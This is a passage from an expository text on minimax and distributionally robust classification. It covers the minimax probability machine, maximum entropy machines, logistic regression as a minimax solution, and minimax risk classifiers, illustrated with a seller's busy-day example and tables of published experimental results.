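If b is k standard deviations above the mean score of ordinary days, the one-sided Chebyshev bound limits the error rate on those days to 1/(1 + k²). The same bound applies to rush days, whose mean score should lie above b. Moving the threshold lowers one limit and raises the other, so the larger limit is smallest when b is the same number κ of standard deviations from both means. The gap between the mean scores is then κ times the sum of the two standard deviations:

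$$\kappa=\frac{a^{\mathsf T}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0a}+\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_1a}}.$$

Doubling all the weights leaves κ unchanged, so we can set the numerator to 1 and minimise the denominator:

$$\min_a\ \sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0a}+\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_1a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\mathsf T}(\mu_1-\mu_0)=1.$$

This is a convex problem with second-order cone constraints, like the portfolio problems earlier.

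Suppose the seller has the following figures, and the two features are uncorrelated within each class.

| Feature | Ordinary days | Rush days |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight orders | mean 20, standard deviation 4 | mean 30, standard deviation 3 |
| Website visits | mean 60, standard deviation 6 | mean 80, standard deviation 8 |

The best score is twice the number of orders plus the number of website visits. Its mean is 100 on ordinary days and 140 on rush days, and its standard deviation is 10 on both. The threshold is 120, so κ = 2 and the error rate is at most 20% for each class. With either feature alone, the limit on the error rate would be 33%. Visits differ more between the classes than orders do, but they get less weight because they vary more within each class.

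If the features were normally distributed, the error rate would be only 2.3%. Lanckriet and colleagues show that the same weights and threshold are also best in that case, so here the worst-case assumption changes the guaranteed accuracy but not the classifier.

They tested the method on five standard data sets. The next table gives the accuracy that the estimated moments guarantee and the accuracy on new data. A Gaussian kernel, which replaces the original features with a much richer set, allows curved boundaries between the classes.

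| Data set | Guaranteed, linear | Achieved, linear | Guaranteed, Gaussian kernel | Achieved, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (simulated) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 83.6% | 97.2% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 33.0% | 74.6% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The method's accuracy on new data was similar to that of support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. But its guarantees treat the estimated moments as exact. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) extended the method to allow for errors in these estimates. If each of the seller's mean scores could be wrong by 0.4 standard deviations, κ would fall to 1.6 and the limit on the error rate would rise to 28%, with the same weights and threshold.

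The guarantee for the diabetes data is worse than that of a coin toss, which is right half the time under every distribution. As with prices, a randomised rule can have a better guarantee than a fixed one.

### Moments that link features and labels

*A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) develops a more general method that allows randomised rules and other losses. The adversary can choose any labels, but must keep the sample's distribution of features and match the sample's average products of the features and the label. The robust decision is the predictor with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

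Suppose the seller now uses one feature x, which compares overnight orders with normal: −2 means far below, −1 slightly below, 1 slightly above and 2 far above. Each value occurs on a quarter of days. The label y is 1 for a busy day and −1 for a quiet one. If above-normal orders always meant a busy day and below-normal orders a quiet one, the average of xy would be 1.5. In the seller's records it is 1.3.

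The obvious classifier predicts a busy day whenever x is positive. Let e₁ be its error rate when x is −1 or 1, and e₂ its error rate when x is −2 or 2. The average of xy is 1.5 − e₁ − 2e₂. Since this average is 1.3, e₁ + 2e₂ = 0.2. The overall error rate, (e₁ + e₂)/2, is therefore at most 10%, which occurs when e₁ = 0.2 and e₂ = 0.

If the average product were only 0.8, the classifier's worst-case error rate would be 35%. By following the obvious prediction only three quarters of the time when x is −1 or 1, the seller could reduce the error rate to 30% under every distribution that fits the facts.

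#### Two losses, two classifiers

A majorant gives the best predictor in general. Let h be the probability that the predictor assigns to y = 1, and let s = wᵀx be a score with weights w. Because the distribution of the features is known, the majorant can include any function g(x):

$$g(x)-\tfrac12\,y\,s.$$

It must be at least as large as the loss for both labels. The *zero-one loss* is the probability of predicting the wrong label, 1 − h if y = 1 and h if y = −1. For a given score, the value of h that allows the smallest g is (1 + s)/2, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this lies outside that range. The weights then minimise the sample average of

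$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1-ys}{2},\ -ys\right\}.$$

Farnia and Tse call this classifier the *maximum entropy machine*. The zero-one loss is linear in h, so the best h is a straight line in the score until it reaches 0 or 1.

The *logarithmic loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the predictor never treats a label as impossible. The two conditions on g now balance when

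$$h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

and the weights minimise the average of ln(1 + e^{−ys}). This is logistic regression, one of the most common methods for estimating probabilities.

When the average product is 1.3, the maximum entropy machine gives a busy day a probability of 100% whenever x is positive. Logistic regression gives a probability of 86% when x is 1 and 97% when x is 2.

Squared error leads to another familiar method, linear regression by least squares. The expected squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments of the features and the target, so it is the same under every distribution in the ambiguity set. No other predictor has a lower worst-case expected error, because under some distribution in the set the least-squares predictor equals the mean of the target given the features.

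#### The link to maximum entropy

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain why entropy appears here. The entropy of a distribution is the smallest expected logarithmic loss that a forecaster who knows the distribution can achieve, so an adversary who moves first picks the distribution with the greatest entropy. When the order of moves makes no difference, forecasting from that distribution also minimises the worst-case loss. Farnia and Tse extend this result to predictions that use features.

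For other losses, Grünwald and Dawid replace entropy with the smallest expected loss achievable under the distribution. For squared error this is the variance, and for zero-one loss it is the probability that the most likely label is wrong. The worst-case distribution therefore depends on the loss. In the seller's example, the two distributions are as follows.

| Loss | Error when x is −1 or 1 | Error when x is −2 or 2 | Overall error of the obvious classifier |
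|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 14.4% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Zero-one | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Farnia and Tse compared the maximum entropy machine with a support vector machine on six data sets. The maximum entropy machine had a lower error rate on five of them, such as 17% against 22% for predicting high income. The exception was chess endgames, where its error rate was 7% against 3%. In a simulation with 200 examples and 10,000 features, the two rates were almost equal, at 20.0% and 20.6%.

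### How uncertain moments become a penalty

Suppose the true average product for each feature i may differ from its estimate by up to εᵢ. As before, the majorant must be priced at the least favourable moments. This adds

$$\frac12\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|w_i|$$

to the quantity that the weights minimise. If the seller's estimate of 1.3 could be wrong by 0.1, the penalty would be 0.05, since the best weight is 1. The limit on the error rate would therefore rise from 10% to 15%. If the error could be as large as 1.3, the feature might have no relation to the label. The best weight would then be 0, and the seller could do no better than toss a coin.

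Machine learning researchers have long used such penalties, called *regularisation*, to stop predictors from fitting noise in the training data. Farnia and Tse show that the form of the penalty depends on how one measures errors in the moments. With squared-error loss, limiting the error in each moment separately gives the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. Limiting the length of the error vector gives a penalty on the length of the weight vector, as in ridge regression.

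This explains what the penalty protects against and in principle determines how large it should be. In their experiments, however, Farnia and Tse tried 21 sizes and kept the one that worked best on held-out data.

### Minimax risk classifiers

Farnia and Tse's ambiguity set contains only distributions with exactly the features in the sample, so it normally excludes the true distribution. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) removed this restriction by introducing *minimax risk classifiers*, for which the adversary chooses the features as well as the labels.

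Let Φ(x, y) be a list of functions of the features and label, with estimated expected values m and error margins ε. The majorant of the zero-one loss is now 1 + φ − wᵀΦ(x, y), where φ is a constant. The classifier must therefore give each label y a probability of at least wᵀΦ(x, y) − φ. Because probabilities add up to 1, this is possible only if no group C of labels requires more than 1 in total. The smallest φ that works is

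$$\varphi(w)=\max_{x,\,C}\ \frac{\sum_{y\in C}w^{\mathsf T}\Phi(x,y)-1}{|C|},$$

where |C| is the number of labels in the group. The classifier's weights solve

$$\min_w\ 1-m^{\mathsf T}w+\varphi(w)+\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,|w_i|.$$

Checking φ at the features in the training data turns this into a linear programme. If the true moments are within the margins, its optimal value is an upper bound on the error rate, apart from a small correction for checking only those features.

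In the one-feature example, Φ(x, y) is xy and the best weight is 1/4. The classifier predicts a busy day with probability 1/2 + x/4. Its expected error rate is 1/2 minus a quarter of the average of xy, whatever the true distribution is. The next table compares the resulting bounds with those for a known distribution of features.

| Average product | Feature distribution known | Feature distribution unknown |
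|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.3 | 10% | 17.5% |
| Between 1.2 and 1.4 | 15% | 20% |

#### Experiments

In *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) tested the method with 1,000 random functions of the original features. The next table gives error rates in per cent for five of their ten data sets and the average for all ten. The fixed version always predicts the label with the highest probability. The Wasserstein method is logistic regression with a Wasserstein set.

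| Data set | Always the commoner label | Minimax, random | Minimax, fixed | Support vector machine | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 44 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Credit approval | 44 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Diabetes | 35 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 30 |
| Ionosphere | 36 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Liver disease | 29 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Average of all ten | 36 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

The fixed version is about as accurate as the support vector machine, though on the liver data neither is much better than ignoring the features. The main advantage of the minimax method is its bound, which differed from the measured error rate by about 5 percentage points for the random version and 10 for the fixed one. The bound can also replace cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The Wasserstein method used one radius for all data sets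 and would probably do better with a tuned radius.

The bounds in these tests were only estimates, because Mazuelas and colleagues set each margin to 0.3 standard errors, while a 95% margin for even a single mean is about two. They found that narrow margins can improve accuracy. If the true moments lie outside the margins, the bound can be too low by at most the sum of the excess errors, each multiplied by the size of its weight. A user who needs a guarantee can train with narrow margins and then calculate a separate bound with wide ones.

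### Moments and distances in recent work

Distance-based sets remain common in robust learning. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a Wasserstein set because it is flexible and has established guarantees for new data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) warns that the standard formulas for the radius can be too cautious. *3D-Learning* (2026) notes that some methods for solving Wasserstein problems assume a convex objective, which deep learning rarely has. Divergence sets exclude any input missing from the training data.

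Moment methods now also work with neural networks. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, train networks with a family of losses

$$\beta\,\big(1-h_y^{1/\beta}\big),$$

where h_y is the probability assigned to the true label. The loss is the zero-one loss when β = 1 and approaches the logarithmic loss as β grows. The next table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images with 100 labels, after random errors in the training labels. The third column is for an older method that uses the same family of losses without the minimax formulation.

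| Corrupted labels | Minimax family | Older method | Logarithmic loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 62.2% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 57.6% |
| 40% | 52.7% | 51.4% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The older method was slightly more accurate on two easier image sets when labels were noisy. The margins for the moments were hundreds of times smaller than the likely sampling error, so the resistance to wrong labels probably comes from the shape of the loss rather than the size of the ambiguity set.

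#### When the data change after training

Narrow margins give little protection if conditions change. In the two-feature example, suppose the mean score on rush days falls from 140 to 130 while the threshold stays at 120. The limit on the error rate for those days then rises from 20% to 50%. A set with wider margins, or a Wasserstein set with a large enough radius, would include the change, but its guarantee would be weaker when nothing changes.

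Moment sets are easy to update because the seller only has to re-estimate some averages. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) builds minimax risk classifiers in this way for a series of changing tasks. But the seller needs new labelled days to re-estimate any average that involves the label.

#### Many features

The number of features has little effect on the error margins. With two labels, 1,000 records and 1,000 functions of the features with values between −1 and 1, a formula from Mazuelas and colleagues gives margins of 0.15 that all hold simultaneously with 95% probability. With a million functions, the margins are 0.19. The total penalty can still be large, because it adds up over all the weights. The minimax probability machine also needs covariances, and images of 28 by 28 pixels have more than 300,000 of them in each class.

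Computing time is a more serious limit. The linear programme for a minimax risk classifier has one constraint for each pairing of a training example with a group of labels, so ten labels give 1,023 constraints per example. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, add constraints and features only as needed. To find the most violated constraint for an example, they sort the labels by score instead of checking every group. Their method cut training time on a set of 70,000 handwritten digits from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. Training on a text data set with 1.36 million features still took 39 hours, compared with 6 for a support vector machine.

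More data cannot make up for a poor choice of moments. Suppose that days are busy whenever overnight orders are far from normal in either direction, and quiet otherwise. The feature x, the deviation of orders from normal, then predicts the label y perfectly. But the average of xy is zero, so a classifier based on that moment alone can guarantee no better than random guessing. Adding the averages of y and x²y would solve the problem. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that if the set of functions is rich enough and grows with the data, the error rate approaches the lowest possible for any classifier.
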